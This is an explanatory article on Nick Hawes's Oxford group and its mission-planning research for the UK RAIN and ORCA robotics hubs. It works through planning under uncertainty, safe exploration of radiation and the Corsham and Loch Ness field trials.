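# Nick Hawes's role in UK robotics hubs for hazardous environments

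## The two hubs, Hawes's group and the planning problem

Nick Hawes is Professor of AI and Robotics at the University of Oxford. He directs the Oxford Robotics Institute and leads one of its research groups, GOALS, which works on mission planning for robots. Mission planning means choosing where a robot goes and which tasks it does, rather than controlling its wheels, legs or thrusters. From the late 2010s the group did part of this work under two publicly funded British research hubs. Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN) developed robots for radioactive sites, and Offshore Robotics for the Certification of Assets (ORCA) developed robots to inspect offshore energy installations.

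Hawes took both his degrees in artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham and became a Reader there before moving to Oxford in September 2017, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's page *Nick Hawes*. From 2013 to 2017 he coordinated STRANDS, a European Union project on mobile robots that run for long periods. His group, GOALS (Goal-Oriented Long-Lived Systems), continues this interest with robots that have to work for days, weeks or months in changing environments. The group aims to build robots that perform better the longer they act in an environment, according to the institute's *Goal Oriented Autonomous Long Lived Systems Research*. It specialises in formal guarantees on robot behaviour. It began with service robots in buildings and then, as the institute's *Mission planning for mobile robots with probabilistic guarantees* describes, turned to underwater and nuclear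 settings, where its models had to account for currents and radiation.

### Why nuclear and offshore sites want robots

Britain has roughly 3,000 tonnes of high-level and 310,000 tonnes of intermediate-level radioactive waste, according to RAIN Hub's Year 3 report, along with hundreds of radioactive facilities to dismantle. People still do most of that work by hand, in protective suits that make them clumsy and slow and add to the waste. Decommissioning THORP, just one reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Cumbria, would take more than a million suited entries. The clean-up was costing the government about £3 billion a year when RAIN won its grant, and UKRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN)*, the public funder's record of that grant, estimates the total at between £90 billion and £220 billion over 120 years.

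Much of the early work is inspection. In *Robotic Inspection for the Nuclear Industry*, the slides of a talk, Hawes explained that low-, intermediate- and high-level waste need different handling, storage and safety cases, and that the upper two categories are expensive to store. An operator therefore has to know what is in a building before deciding what to do with it. The slides also list the remaining obstacles: a robot that gets stuck becomes more waste, radiation damages electronics, signals may not reach the robot, and site operators have to trust it enough to let it in.

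Offshore, the hazards are weather, height and deep water. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (2021) describes how operators inspect wind farms, using underwater vehicles for the foundations and cables, drones for the blades, and crawling robots for the towers. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), the official evaluation of the programme that paid for both hubs, reports that inspection for certification is labour-intensive, risky and costly, and that the regulations did not deal well with autonomous machines. The evaluators also reported that operators who cannot tell what a remote robot is doing, or why, tend to abort missions that are going well.

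### What the hubs did

The programme began in 2017 with about £112 million of government money. It funded four university-led hubs (two nuclear, one for space, and ORCA) and a larger number of industrial projects.

The University of Manchester led RAIN, with the roboticist Barry Lennox as director. Its founding partners were six other universities, including Oxford, and RACE, the robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The grant application set targets of cutting decommissioning costs and raising productivity by more than 20 per cent, with no human entries into radioactive facilities. These were ambitions for the industry, and nobody has shown that the hub achieved them.

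RAIN deployed robots at nuclear sites. Its best-known machine, CARMA, drives itself across large floors looking for radioactive contamination. In May 2019 it was working in an active area of Sellafield, the first fully autonomous robot on the site, though Technopolis and Ipsos MORI note that the contamination was already known and was not hazardous. The firm Nuvia hoped to have CARMA on the market by late 2020. The evaluators could not establish whether it had, and they report that a disagreement over priorities kept the first version from being commercialised. A second robot, MIRRAX, changes shape to fit through a narrow access port. It was the first robot to enter Sellafield's Magnox reprocessing facility, where it produced a 3D image of rooms that no one had entered for years. (*MIRRAX* (2022), the robot's technical paper, gives the port's width as 150 mm, while Hawes's slides give 120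 mm.) At Dounreay in Scotland, a robot called Vega went into an active drain, and the site's operator told the hub that the job had saved it more than £5 million.

By January 2022 RAIN had worked in over 40 simulated environments, physical and digital, and in five active ones. The Sellafield work also helped bring about RAICo, a shared robotics facility in Cumbria. But the evaluators judged adoption by end users to be low across the whole programme, partly because the technology was immature and partly because of customers' understandable caution.

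ORCA aimed to make robots that could inspect offshore structures, make decisions on their own and give regulators grounds to certify them. Its research plan covered mapping with several robots at once, planning and replanning when something fails, communication between robot and operator, and systems that could "self-certify" by supplying evidence of their own safe operation. More than 100 researchers produced over 260 papers. Industry was harder to win over because companies were unsure what to invest in and the early-stage research often lacked a business case. The hub still gained 24 industrial partners, ran more than ten field trials and produced one spin-out company. The evaluators' main example of its technology is MIRIAM, a chatbot that lets an operator ask an underwater vehicle what it is doing.

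### Hawes's part in them

In his talk, Hawes presented CARMA, MIRRAX and a radiation survey at Chernobyl, which were the hub's results rather than his own. CARMA grew out of a research post funded by Manchester, Sellafield and the National Nuclear Laboratory. The MIRRAX paper covers hardware, wheel arrangements and trajectory control, not mission planning. According to RAIN Hub, the Bristol team carried out the Chernobyl survey with a four-legged Spot robot. Oxford's own successes in RAIN did not all come from GOALS either. UKRI says a laser scanner from the Oxford institute mapped the inside of the fusion reactor JET in 20 minutes, a job that took a day and a half by hand, but does not connect the scanner with Hawes's group.

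RAIN Hub's *RAIN-Hub-Year-Two-Report* names Ioannis Havoutis, of the institute's Dynamic Robot Systems Group, as leader of the Oxford team, not Hawes. In its third year, RAIN Hub named Bruno Lacerda, a senior researcher at the institute, as lead researcher on mission planning. Lacerda described the planning problem as a trade-off between inspecting as much of a site as possible and limiting the robot's exposure to radiation.

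Hawes is connected to the hub through funding, co-authorship and supervision. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018), a paper on teams of robots, acknowledges RAIN funding for Lacerda and Hawes. Hawes also co-wrote later work on safe exploration, including *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction* (Stephens, Budd and colleagues, 2024). Matthew Budd, a doctoral student in the group, worked on both hazardous sites and underwater vehicles, and Hawes and Lacerda co-wrote all five papers in his thesis. In *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments* (2025), Budd thanks Hawes for finding "interesting and challenging projects" throughout the doctorate and Lacerda for carefully reviewing every publication. This is a fairly ordinary division of labour between the head of a group and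 a senior researcher. It suggests that Hawes shaped which problems the group took on, though it doesn't establish who had which idea.

The evidence for ORCA is thinner. The GOALS page links the hub to the group's models of ocean currents, research that the group later continued at Loch Ness. None of these documents gives Hawes a formal title in either hub, and his profile at the institute mentions STRANDS but neither RAIN nor ORCA. The safest description is that he led a group whose mission-planning research was part of both hubs.

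### Planning when the outcome is uncertain

The group's methods rest on a few ideas that a small example can carry. Suppose a robot has to inspect a tank on the far side of a building. A long corridor gets it there in 9 minutes and is always clear. A short corridor takes 4 minutes, but three times in ten something blocks it at the halfway point, and the robot finds out only on arriving there. It must then drive back and take the long way round. (All the numbers here are invented.)

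A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a way of writing this down. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every outcome of every action, and a cost or reward. Here the cost is time, and five states are enough:

- at the start, with the short corridor untried
- halfway along the short corridor, with the way ahead clear
- halfway along the short corridor, with the way ahead blocked
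- back at the start, knowing that the short corridor is blocked
- at the tank

The start appears twice because the robot has to remember that it found the corridor blocked. In an MDP, what happens next may depend only on the present state and action, so anything the robot needs to remember has to be part of the state. If the two starts were merged, a robot returning from the blockage would be in the same state as when it began, and the same rule would send it back into the blocked corridor.

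That rule, called a *policy*, gives the robot's next action in each state. Unlike a route, a policy also covers what to do when things go wrong, as in "Try the short corridor, and if it is blocked, go back and take the long one."

To compare policies, the planner works backwards from the tank, where the remaining cost is zero. From the start with the short corridor known to be blocked, the cost is 9 minutes. From the blocked halfway point it is 2 minutes back plus those 9, which makes 11. From the clear halfway point it is 2. Driving to the halfway point costs 2 minutes in itself, so the expected cost of trying the short corridor first is

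2 + (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 11) = 6.7 minutes

against 9 for the long corridor. The short one wins on average, although on three days in ten the robot will take 13 minutes. In general, the expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where C is the immediate cost, T the probability of landing in state s′, V the expected cost from there on, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In a real building, where the robot can go round in circles, no one can simply work backwards. A standard algorithm called value iteration starts from a guess at every V and recalculates each from its neighbours until the numbers settle.

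Expected time leaves out a good deal that a nuclear operator cares about. Suppose the far end of the short corridor runs beside a red zone, and a robot leaving by that end strays into it 2 per cent of the time, which ends the mission. One could add a large penalty in minutes for this, but nobody knows how many minutes a contaminated robot is worth. *Temporal logic* lets the operator state the requirement directly. It is a formal language for conditions over time, and its two most useful operators here are F, "eventually", and G, "always". The mission becomes

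F tank ∧ G ¬red

or in words: eventually reach the tank, and never enter the red zone. Software turns each part of the formula into a small automaton, which keeps track of whether the robot has done the task and whether it has broken the rule. It then combines these with the MDP, so that every state records both where the robot is and how the mission stands. Finding the policy most likely to satisfy the formula is then a matter of finding the one most likely to reach a successful state, and value iteration can do that too.

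For the policy that tries the short corridor first, the probability of success is

(0.7 × 0.98) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.986

because the robot passes the red zone only when the corridor is clear. For the long corridor it is 1. These figures are *probabilistic guarantees*: computed probabilities that a policy will meet its specification. They can also reverse the decision. Faruq and colleagues describe a way of ranking objectives strictly, in which the planner first maximises the probability of success and only then, among the policies that tie, minimises cost. On that rule the robot takes the long corridor and accepts 2.3 more minutes on average to remove a 1.4 per cent risk. Another operator might set a threshold of 98 per cent and keep the quicker policy. The mathematics does not settle which of them is right.

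A guarantee of this kind is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the short corridor is actually blocked six times in ten, above the break-even point of five in nine, trying it first takes 9.4 minutes on average and the robot should have gone the long way. If the robot strays into the red zone 10 per cent of the time instead of 2, the true chance of success is 0.93, but the calculated chance will still be 0.986. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, so checking it would not reveal that the probabilities were wrong.

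For a service robot this is a manageable problem, since it drives the same corridors every day and can count how often it gets through. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) even uses different success probabilities for different times of day. Budd separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance, such as whether a trolley is in the way this morning, and no amount of data will remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from facts the robot may not know, such as how often trolleys stand there, which it can learn from more trips. A robot entering a sealed nuclear building for the first time has made no trips, and some of the mistakes it could learn from must not happen even once. Lacerda's work for RAIN therefore needed models that predict radiation in places the robot has not yet visited,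 and a measure of how far to trust each prediction.

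## Planning for nuclear sites: robot teams and unknown radiation

Before the group took up unknown radiation, it worked on a simpler case, in which robots operate in a building their operators know well. The planner has reliable probabilities, but any robot may fail partway through a mission and leave its tasks to the others. Faruq and colleagues had in mind service robots for jobs such as moving stock or patrolling, but the problem matters more at a nuclear site, where people cannot easily go in and finish the job.

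### Sharing tasks among robots that may fail

Planners for robot teams usually work in two stages. One program allocates the tasks using rough estimates of their difficulty, and then each robot plans for the tasks it has received. The drawback is that the tasks are allocated without the information that planning would provide.

Suppose two robots are available to inspect two tanks behind the same doorway, and each robot has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the doorway. (These numbers are invented too.) If the allocator evaluates each task separately, every pairing of robot and tank has a 90 per cent chance of success, so it may send one robot to each tank. But that plan works only if both robots get through, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Sending one robot to both tanks has a 90 per cent chance of success because it needs only one crossing.

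Faruq and colleagues find the better allocation by solving the two problems together. Each robot has its own MDP, with a failure state that the robot can never leave. As with a single robot, the planner combines this MDP with the task automata to form a product. A task such as "eventually visit tank A" is either done or not done, so each such task doubles the number of states.

The next step is to connect the robots' models. On a map with 30 positions, a joint model that records where every robot is at once would have 900 joint positions for two robots and 27,000 for three. The group instead adapted a method that Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas had devised for robots whose actions always work, and placed the models end to end. The planner starts with robot 1. At any point where no task is half finished, it may take a *switch transition*, which ends robot 1's share of the mission and moves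 to robot 2's starting position, keeping the record of which tasks are done. Robot 2 gets the remaining tasks. A route through this chain therefore both allocates the tasks and plans how to do them, and value iteration finds the route most likely to complete the mission. The chain is used only for planning, and the real robots all set off together.

This first plan does not reassign the tasks of a robot that fails. To reassign them, the planner has to work out where the other robots will be when the failure happens, so it now has to track the whole team over time. It keeps this manageable by considering only the actions in the first plan. When it reaches a state in which a robot has failed, it solves the allocation again from that state. It handles the most probable failures first, so an operator who stops the calculation early still has a plan for those. In the doorway example, robot 2 takes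 over both tanks if robot 1 breaks down, which raises the probability of success to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99.

The group tested the method on a simulated map with 30 positions, two robots and five places where each robot could fail. With nine tasks, the chain had 2 × 30 × 2⁹ = 30,720 states, while the full joint model had 30 × 30 × 2⁹ = 460,800. Planning took 4.40 seconds with the chain and 3,218 seconds (almost 54 minutes) with the joint model. Both gave the same probability of success, though the chain does not guarantee the best answer in general. Each added task still doubles the number of states in the chain, and in further runs with four and eight robots, planning time grew exponentially with the number of tasks.

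The speed depends on strong assumptions. Tasks must be independent, and each must be something one robot can do alone. The robots never get in each other's way, and communication between them is perfect. An action either has its intended result or puts the robot out of service, so a robot cannot end up in the wrong corridor and carry on from there. Without that last restriction, robot 2's instructions could depend on how robot 1's mission turned out, which nobody knows when the two set off.

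These assumptions could easily fail in a nuclear building. Thick walls block radio. If robot 1 breaks down in the only doorway, robot 2 cannot reach the tanks, and the true probability of success is 0.9, not 0.99. The same is true if robot 1 failed because of something about the doorway rather than by chance. For example, if unmeasured radiation disabled robot 1, robot 2 will drive into it as well.

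Later work relaxes parts of this. *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures* (2024) looks for the plan that departs least from the original requirements when failures make a mission impossible to complete in full. *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty with Temporal Logic* (2025) uses an upper bound on the uncertainty in each robot's movements, rather than exact transition probabilities, to calculate a lower bound on the chance of completing a task. Someone still has to supply the upper bound, and setting it too low makes the method overstate the guaranteed chance of success.

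### Predicting radiation that nobody has measured

By RAIN's third year the group was working on sites where no one knows in advance where the radioactive sources are, as Lacerda described in *Mission Planning Under Uncertainty in Nuclear Environments*. The fullest account of the resulting method is a 2024 paper with Stephens and Budd as joint first authors. Oxford's record of the paper lists the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council as its funder but does not mention RAIN, and the link to the hub is through an earlier version of the method, from 2020. The aim is for the robot to explore as much of a building as possible without entering any place where the radiation level is above a fixed limit. This limit does not apply to the total dose the robot builds up over the mission.

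A radiation sensor measures only the spot where the robot is standing, and its readings are noisy. A *Gaussian process* estimates the levels elsewhere, based on the assumption that places close together have similar levels. For each unvisited place it gives a bell curve, with a mean (the best prediction) and a standard deviation (how far off that prediction might be). A setting called the lengthscale determines how far away a reading affects the predictions, and most of the group's radiation tests set it to two metres. A single accurate reading then roughly halves the standard deviation one metre away and barely changes it four metres away.

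A plain Gaussian process does not suit radiation very well. Radiation levels can differ by factors of thousands within one room, they cannot be negative, and the error in a reading grows with the level. The group therefore modelled the logarithm of the level. When it repeated its simulations without the logarithm, robots broke the safety limit considerably more often.

The probability that a place is safe is the share of the bell curve below the limit. Suppose the limit is 80, the predicted level is 60 and the standard deviation is 10 (leaving logarithms aside). The limit is two standard deviations above the prediction, so the probability that the place is safe is about 97.7 per cent. If the standard deviation is 20, the limit is only one standard deviation away and the probability falls to 84.1 per cent. A planner that only compared 60 with 80 would treat the two places alike. The group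 required 99 per cent in its radiation tests, so the robot could not have entered either place until it had taken enough readings nearby to bring the standard deviation below about 8.6.

### Choosing where to go next

The planner now has to combine these probabilities with the robot's movements. It builds what the group calls an *estimated MDP*, in which each state consists of a place and a range of radiation levels. For the nuclear tests two ranges were enough, safe and unsafe. The probability of moving into a state is

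T(arrive at v′ with level in I′) = T(arrive at v′) × P(level at v′ is in I′)

where the first factor comes from the model of the robot's movement and the second from the Gaussian process. If the robot always arrives where it is heading, the place in the first example becomes a 97.7 per cent chance of a safe state and a 2.3 per cent chance of an unsafe one. If it gets there only nine times in ten, the chance of arriving there safely is 0.9 × 0.977 = 0.88. This is an ordinary MDP, and existing software can calculate the chance of reaching any place without passing through an unsafe state.

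The planner uses it to pick a goal. It starts with unvisited places that are probably safe but whose radiation level is still uncertain. For each one it calculates the probability of getting there safely and, supposing the place itself turns out to be safe, of getting back to somewhere the robot has already been. Both have to reach the threshold, p_min. Without the second condition, the robot could drive into a safe pocket with no safe way out. The planner scores the places that pass as

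variance × cost^(−γ₁) × (p_reach × p_return − p_min²)^γ₂

so that a place scores well if its level is very uncertain, if it is cheap to reach, and if the journey is comfortably above the threshold. The two exponents set how much cost and safety count. After every move the robot takes a reading and updates the Gaussian process, and the planner checks whether the rest of the route still meets the threshold. If not, it chooses another goal. When no place qualifies, the exploration ends. Budd classes this as a replanning method, halfway between working out everything in advance and recalculating all the time.

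Risk adds up along a route. A route through five unvisited places, each 99.5 per cent safe, is only 97.5 per cent safe, so it is ruled out if the threshold is 99 per cent. The robot therefore tends to move through unfamiliar territory a few places at a time, measuring as it goes.

The algorithm has two versions. *SafeEstMDP-Process* starts with a map of the building and learns only the radiation. *SafeEstMDP-Map* also builds the map, using laser scans, and scores places by how much unseen space the robot could view from them. With this scoring alone, the robot would get stuck at a corner if the spot with a view round it was too far away to count as safe and the nearer spots revealed nothing new. The group therefore let the planner choose a place that offers no new view if it brings the robot closer to one that does.

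### What SafeMDP guarantees and SafeEstMDP does not

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) had already combined a Gaussian process with a guaranteed way back. It introduced SafeMDP, the algorithm the Oxford group compared with its own. SafeMDP starts from a small area known to be safe and extends it one step at a time, always keeping a safe return route. It assumes that every move has its intended result, which is false if a robot slips on rubble.

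In exchange, a theorem guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state while exploring and eventually finds all the safe territory it can reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The operator chooses δ. The main conditions are that the starting area is safe, the sensor noise is bounded, and the hazard varies smoothly, with a known limit on how fast it can change from place to place. Turchetta and colleagues point out that no method could ensure safety if the hazard could jump without warning.

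The theorem requires so much caution that the researchers did not apply it in full. They tested a simulated rover on a real height map of Mars, using a less conservative setting that aims at safety in each iteration rather than over all of them. The rover explored more than 80 per cent of the ground it could safely reach and did not attempt an unsafe slope.

SafeEstMDP handles uncertain movement and can plan several steps ahead, but its 99 per cent safety threshold applies to each choice of goal, not to the whole run. If a robot chose 50 goals and each carried the full 1 per cent risk, independently of the others, it would have only a 61 per cent chance of getting through them all. Most choices are much safer than the threshold requires, so real runs should do far better. The planner also looks only for the best next place to measure, because planning the whole sequence of measurements would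 take far more computation and the model is too inaccurate early on to justify it.

### Results in simulation

The 2020 version of the method used radiation data that a wheeled robot had collected at a neutron laboratory in Lancaster. According to RAIN Hub, the Gaussian process predicted radiation levels about as well from a third of the readings as from all of them, if the algorithm chose which readings to use. In simulations built from the same data, the algorithm finished exploring in 52 per cent of the time a leading alternative needed, with 56 per cent fewer observations.

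For the 2024 paper, the group compared SafeEstMDP-Process with SafeMDP in a simulated reactor room and a simulated mine, using 20 random radiation layouts and 400 runs for each algorithm. The two explored about equally well, and neither broke the safety limit, but SafeEstMDP needed less travel, about a fifth as much in the most favourable layout. SafeMDP sends the robot to whichever useful place is most uncertain, however far away it is, while SafeEstMDP takes the journey into account. The group had discarded layouts in which less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the area was safely reachable, so the results do not cover buildings that are nearly all clean or nearly all contaminated.

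Some runs achieved very little. A robot that started beside an unsafe area hardly moved, because it could not be sure enough that anywhere else was safe. In another layout, most runs covered about 80 per cent of the safe area, but a few stopped at less than 10 per cent after unluckily high readings near a corner. These mission failures did not compromise safety, so at a nuclear site they are preferable to failures that do.

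The most informative test changed the lengthscale, which tells the model how smoothly radiation varies:

| Lengthscale | Runs that broke the safety limit | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | not stated | almost always 20% of the safe area or less |
| 2.0 m | 0.5% | more |
| 2.5 m | 3.25% | most reliable coverage |

Increasing the lengthscale by half a metre turned a robot that barely explored into a usable one, but another half metre made breaches more than six times as common. (The 0.5 per cent in the middle row is two breaches in 400 runs, although the main comparison recorded none at the same setting.) The threshold was 99 per cent throughout. With the longer lengthscale, the Gaussian process was too confident about places the robot had not measured. The researchers could compare the settings with the true radiation in these simulations, but an operator at a real site would have to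 choose the lengthscale before anyone had measured the radiation there.

The group tested SafeEstMDP-Map against simpler rules, with 30 runs for each of three layouts in both environments. A planner that used only the predicted level and ignored the uncertainty often led the robot into unsafe places. One that turned back whenever the reading passed 30 per cent of the limit was almost always safe but tended to explore less, while one that waited until 80 per cent explored more but exceeded the limit far more often. SafeEstMDP-Map gave the best balance between safety and exploration, though it also exceeded the limit in some layouts, which the group attributed to the Gaussian process not fitting the radiation. The method can also deal with other hazards, such as unknown currents that could push an underwater vehicle into shallow water. In 30 simulated missions, the vehicle never entered an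 unsafe area.

### The trial at Corsham

The group then ran SafeEstMDP-Map on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot in an underground mine at Corsham in Wiltshire. The passages were narrow and badly lit, with obstacles on the ground. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots*, Hawes's group supplied the exploration algorithm and the mission planning, and the institute's Dynamic Robot Systems Group supplied the mapping. The institute described the work as the first demonstration of this type of exploration algorithm on a real robot.

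The team tested the robot in a real mine but simulated the radiation for their own safety. A computer tracked the robot's position on a map made beforehand and calculated what a sensor would have read there if radiation sources had been present. The exploration algorithm did not have that map and had to build its own.

In the run that Stephens and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first went towards the most open part of the mine and found the corridor blocked. It turned back, mapped a room and set off in another direction. As the simulated readings rose, it began to advance one place at a time, or to take extra readings near the edge of the known area. It stopped when none of the places ahead was safe enough and there was nothing left to explore from those behind. In three full runs, it explored 348, 322 and 345 of the roughly 400 accessible square metres, and never broke the safety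 limit.

The trial is good evidence that the planner can run on a robot's own computer with an imperfect map that is still growing. It is much weaker evidence that the planner is safe, because three runs without a breach, all with the same radiation layout, are too few to reveal a failure rate of a few per cent. *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes Spot robots working at the site with radiation sensors fitted by the company Createc. Their use there shows that the robot is suitable for nuclear sites, but not that the Oxford planner is.

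Real radiation may also be harder to predict than the simulated radiation was. In Stephens and colleagues' formula, the level falls with the square of the distance from each source, and walls do not weaken it. In a real plant, concrete or lead can make the level change abruptly from one side of a doorway to the other. A Gaussian process trained on low readings from the shielded side will predict low levels beyond the doorway, with a small standard deviation, so the planner may send the robot through.

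## Planning for underwater robots: the Loch Ness trial

At Corsham the robot could find its position by scanning the walls around it, but a small autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no comparable method. GPS signals do not reach it below the surface, and its own estimate of its position can be wrong by 10 to 30 per cent of the distance it has travelled. Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues tested a planner for such vehicles in Loch Ness in November 2021 and describe it in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (2022).

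The vehicle's task is to collect data from sensors moored under water. Such sensors can monitor the climate, wildlife or industrial equipment, but retrieving their data is expensive. A research ship has to visit RAPID, a set of climate instruments in the North Atlantic, every 18 months. An AUV could visit the sensors instead. But cheap acoustic modems send only a few hundred bits a second, so the vehicle may not have time to collect all the data from every sensor, and it has no advance information about which sensors hold anything valuable.

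The trial was part of HUDSON, a project that a partnership fund at ORCA paid for. This funding is the clearest link between Hawes's group and the hub, although the project was about collecting data rather than certifying offshore structures. The Oxford group worked with the National Oceanography Centre and Newcastle University. Budd developed the planning method.

### Places defined by which sensors answer

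One approach would be to divide the loch into a grid and track the probability that the vehicle is in each square. This treats the problem as a *partially observable* MDP. The planner has to consider every possible spread of probabilities as well as every position, which usually takes far too long to do in advance.

The group avoided the problem by treating the vehicle as being at a sensor's waypoint under water whenever it can communicate with that sensor, regardless of its exact position. Where two sensors are close together, there can also be a waypoint between them where it can communicate with both. The vehicle therefore needs to know its position only well enough to collect data.

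To reach a waypoint, the vehicle heads for it and starts sending acoustic signals when it should be close. The time each reply takes gives the distance to that sensor, which the vehicle also uses to correct its position. If the target is a two-sensor waypoint and only one sensor replies, the vehicle is at that sensor's own waypoint and can collect data there. If neither replies, the vehicle is lost, so it surfaces for a GPS fix and continues from the nearest surface waypoint.

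The planner estimates the probability of each outcome by simulating the trip many times with different currents, instrument errors and lost signals. In Budd's example, five of ten simulated trips reach both sensors, four end at a second waypoint and one at a third, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

### Adding time and data to the model

Trips also vary in length, and the mission has a deadline. A *timed MDP* deals with this by giving each action a range of possible durations and including the time in every state. The chance of arriving at s′ exactly *k* minutes after leaving s is

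T(s, a, s′) × P(the trip takes *k* minutes)

If half of all trips reach both sensors, and 60 per cent of those take five minutes, the vehicle has a 30 per cent chance of reaching both in five minutes. Each waypoint now appears in the model once for every time step, so the policy can send the vehicle to a distant sensor early in the mission and keep it close to home later.

Including the time makes the model much larger but easier to solve. The vehicle can return to a place only at a later time, so the planner can start at the deadline and work backwards in a single pass.

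The remaining part of the model covers data transfer, which is unpredictable because packets get lost. The planner divides each sensor's data into blocks. If data arrive at an average of λ bytes a second and a block holds *b* bytes, the chance of collecting the whole block within *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−λt/b)

A typical data rate in the trial was 1.4 bytes a second, which was low partly because the team chose cautious communication settings. At that rate, a 250-byte block takes about three minutes on average, and the vehicle has a 29 per cent chance of finishing it within one minute. Data about rare events, such as a passing animal, scored 5 points a byte, and routine measurements scored 1. Each sensor sent its most valuable data first, so a minute of collecting was worth about 420 points at a sensor with event data and 84 at one without.

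The model records a sensor's contents as unknown until the vehicle receives a summary from it. Each sensor sends out a summary every 30 seconds. When one arrives, the mission moves to a state that records how much event data the sensor holds, and the policy may give a different instruction for that state. The planner has already accounted for every summary the model allows, weighted by a rough initial guess that large amounts of event data are rare.

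### Why the group computed the policy beforehand

The vehicle was an ecoSUB, about a metre long and weighing less than 12 kg, with a 500 MHz processor that was too weak for this kind of planning. The group therefore solved the model on shore and loaded the policy onto the vehicle as a database of about 1 GB. During the mission, the vehicle only had to look up its current state and carry out the action listed there. The database covered every state in the model, including ones the vehicle should never reach, so the vehicle would still have an instruction if something unlikely happened.

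However, the vehicle cannot learn about the loch during a mission. A steady current that slows it down on one trip will probably slow it down on the next trip in that direction, but the table uses the same probabilities for both. The planner therefore treats epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatoric. Budd argues that this matters little here because one short mission provides too little information about the currents to change the vehicle's decisions.

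Storing every state also limits the size of the network. In the trial's model, the amount of data remaining on each sensor was either unknown or at one of five levels. Five sensors therefore have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and ten would have more than 60 million. The model repeats these combinations for each of ten waypoints and every time step. Budd and colleagues call this exponential growth the method's main limitation. They suggest treating clusters of sensors as one, or searching only the states that a good policy is likely to reach.

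The policy also lacks the kind of guarantee the group specialises in. It maximises the expected value of the data, and the vehicle must finish at a recovery point. Budd explains that stating the recovery requirement in temporal logic would have made the model harder to solve, so the group instead added a large reward for reaching the recovery point.

### What happened in the loch

The team moored five sensors in Urquhart Bay, the farthest two roughly 800 metres apart, and gave the vehicle 75 minutes for each mission. For comparison, the team also ran a baseline of the sort that operators commonly use. The baseline visits every sensor by the shortest route and divides the collecting time according to how much valuable data each is expected to hold. Since the initial estimate was the same for all five sensors, each received an equal share of the time.

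The 2022 paper reports one field mission with each method. The policy scored 8,860 and the baseline 5,256, a difference of 69 per cent. Budd's thesis gives the full set of missions, including two more with the policy and a second test in which the planner knew beforehand what each sensor held:

| Mission | Date (Nov 2021) | Score | Event data (bytes) | Routine data (bytes) | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
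| Contents unknown: baseline | 11 | 5,256 | 952 | 496 | 1.4 |
| Contents unknown: policy | 13 | 5,560 | 1,112 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Contents unknown: policy | 13 | 8,860 | 1,660 | 560 | 1.4 |
| Contents unknown: policy | 14 | 9,284 | 1,764 | 464 | 1.6 |
| Contents known: baseline | 10 | 7,828 | 1,220 | 1,728 | 1.3 |
| Contents known: policy | 13 | 7,140 | 1,136 | 1,460 | 1.4 |

A single mission can show that the system works. The vehicle found the sensors, read their summaries, looked up its actions and came back. The mission that scored 8,860 also shows the policy adapting. The vehicle skipped the most distant sensor, stopped where it could reach two others at once, and collected the event data from both before taking routine measurements from either.

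One mission cannot show how much better the policy is on average. The vehicle ran the policy twice in a row on 13 November, and the scores differed by 3,300 points, mainly because sound carried less well during the first run. That difference is almost as large as the 3,604-point gap between the two missions in the 2022 paper. All three policy missions beat the baseline, but the baseline ran only once with unknown contents, so it is unclear whether 5,256 was a typical score for it.

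The simulations are better evidence of an average difference. Over 20 repeats of the same scenario, the policy averaged 7,939 points (standard deviation 800) and the baseline 5,527 (standard deviation 1,454). A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. However, the group had adjusted the simulators to match conditions in the loch, and the planner used the same models to build its policy. The weakest field mission was also about three standard deviations below the simulated average, which suggests that real conditions vary more than the simulated ones did. For the thesis, Budd tested the policy with a separate, less favourable model of underwater sound. The policy scored 60 per cent more than the baseline when position signals came every 10 seconds, and more than twice as much when they came more than 45 seconds apart.

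The field missions hardly tested this last advantage, because the vehicle pinged the sensors every three seconds and its position estimate was less than five metres off when it surfaced. The main uncertainty was what the sensors held, and when the team removed that too, the baseline scored slightly higher than the policy. The vehicle then visited all five sensors under both methods, but it spent longer travelling under the policy, so it had less time to collect data. Budd considers the two results comparable. This kind of planning seems worthwhile when the vehicle has something to find out and too little time to visit every sensor. Otherwise, a fixed tour seems to do about as well.

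November was also a good time for the trial. In July, a layer of warm water had bent sound downwards, which cut the working range to about 600 metres and left silent patches closer in.

### Learning the currents during one mission

Over longer distances, currents affect a vehicle more, and it has more time to measure them. The group began studying this before the Loch Ness trial, with funding from both RAIN and ORCA. In *Time-Bounded Mission Planning in Time-Varying Domains with Semi-MDPs and Gaussian Processes* (2020), Duckworth, Lacerda and Hawes used a Gaussian process to predict changing currents from the vehicle's readings. They simulated missions with tight deadlines, using real forecasts for three areas of the Atlantic and the Norwegian Sea. The vehicle arrived in time in 37 per cent of missions, compared with 30 per cent for a planner that ignored the currents and 53 per cent for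 one given the exact currents. Average planning time rose from 5 seconds to 163 seconds.

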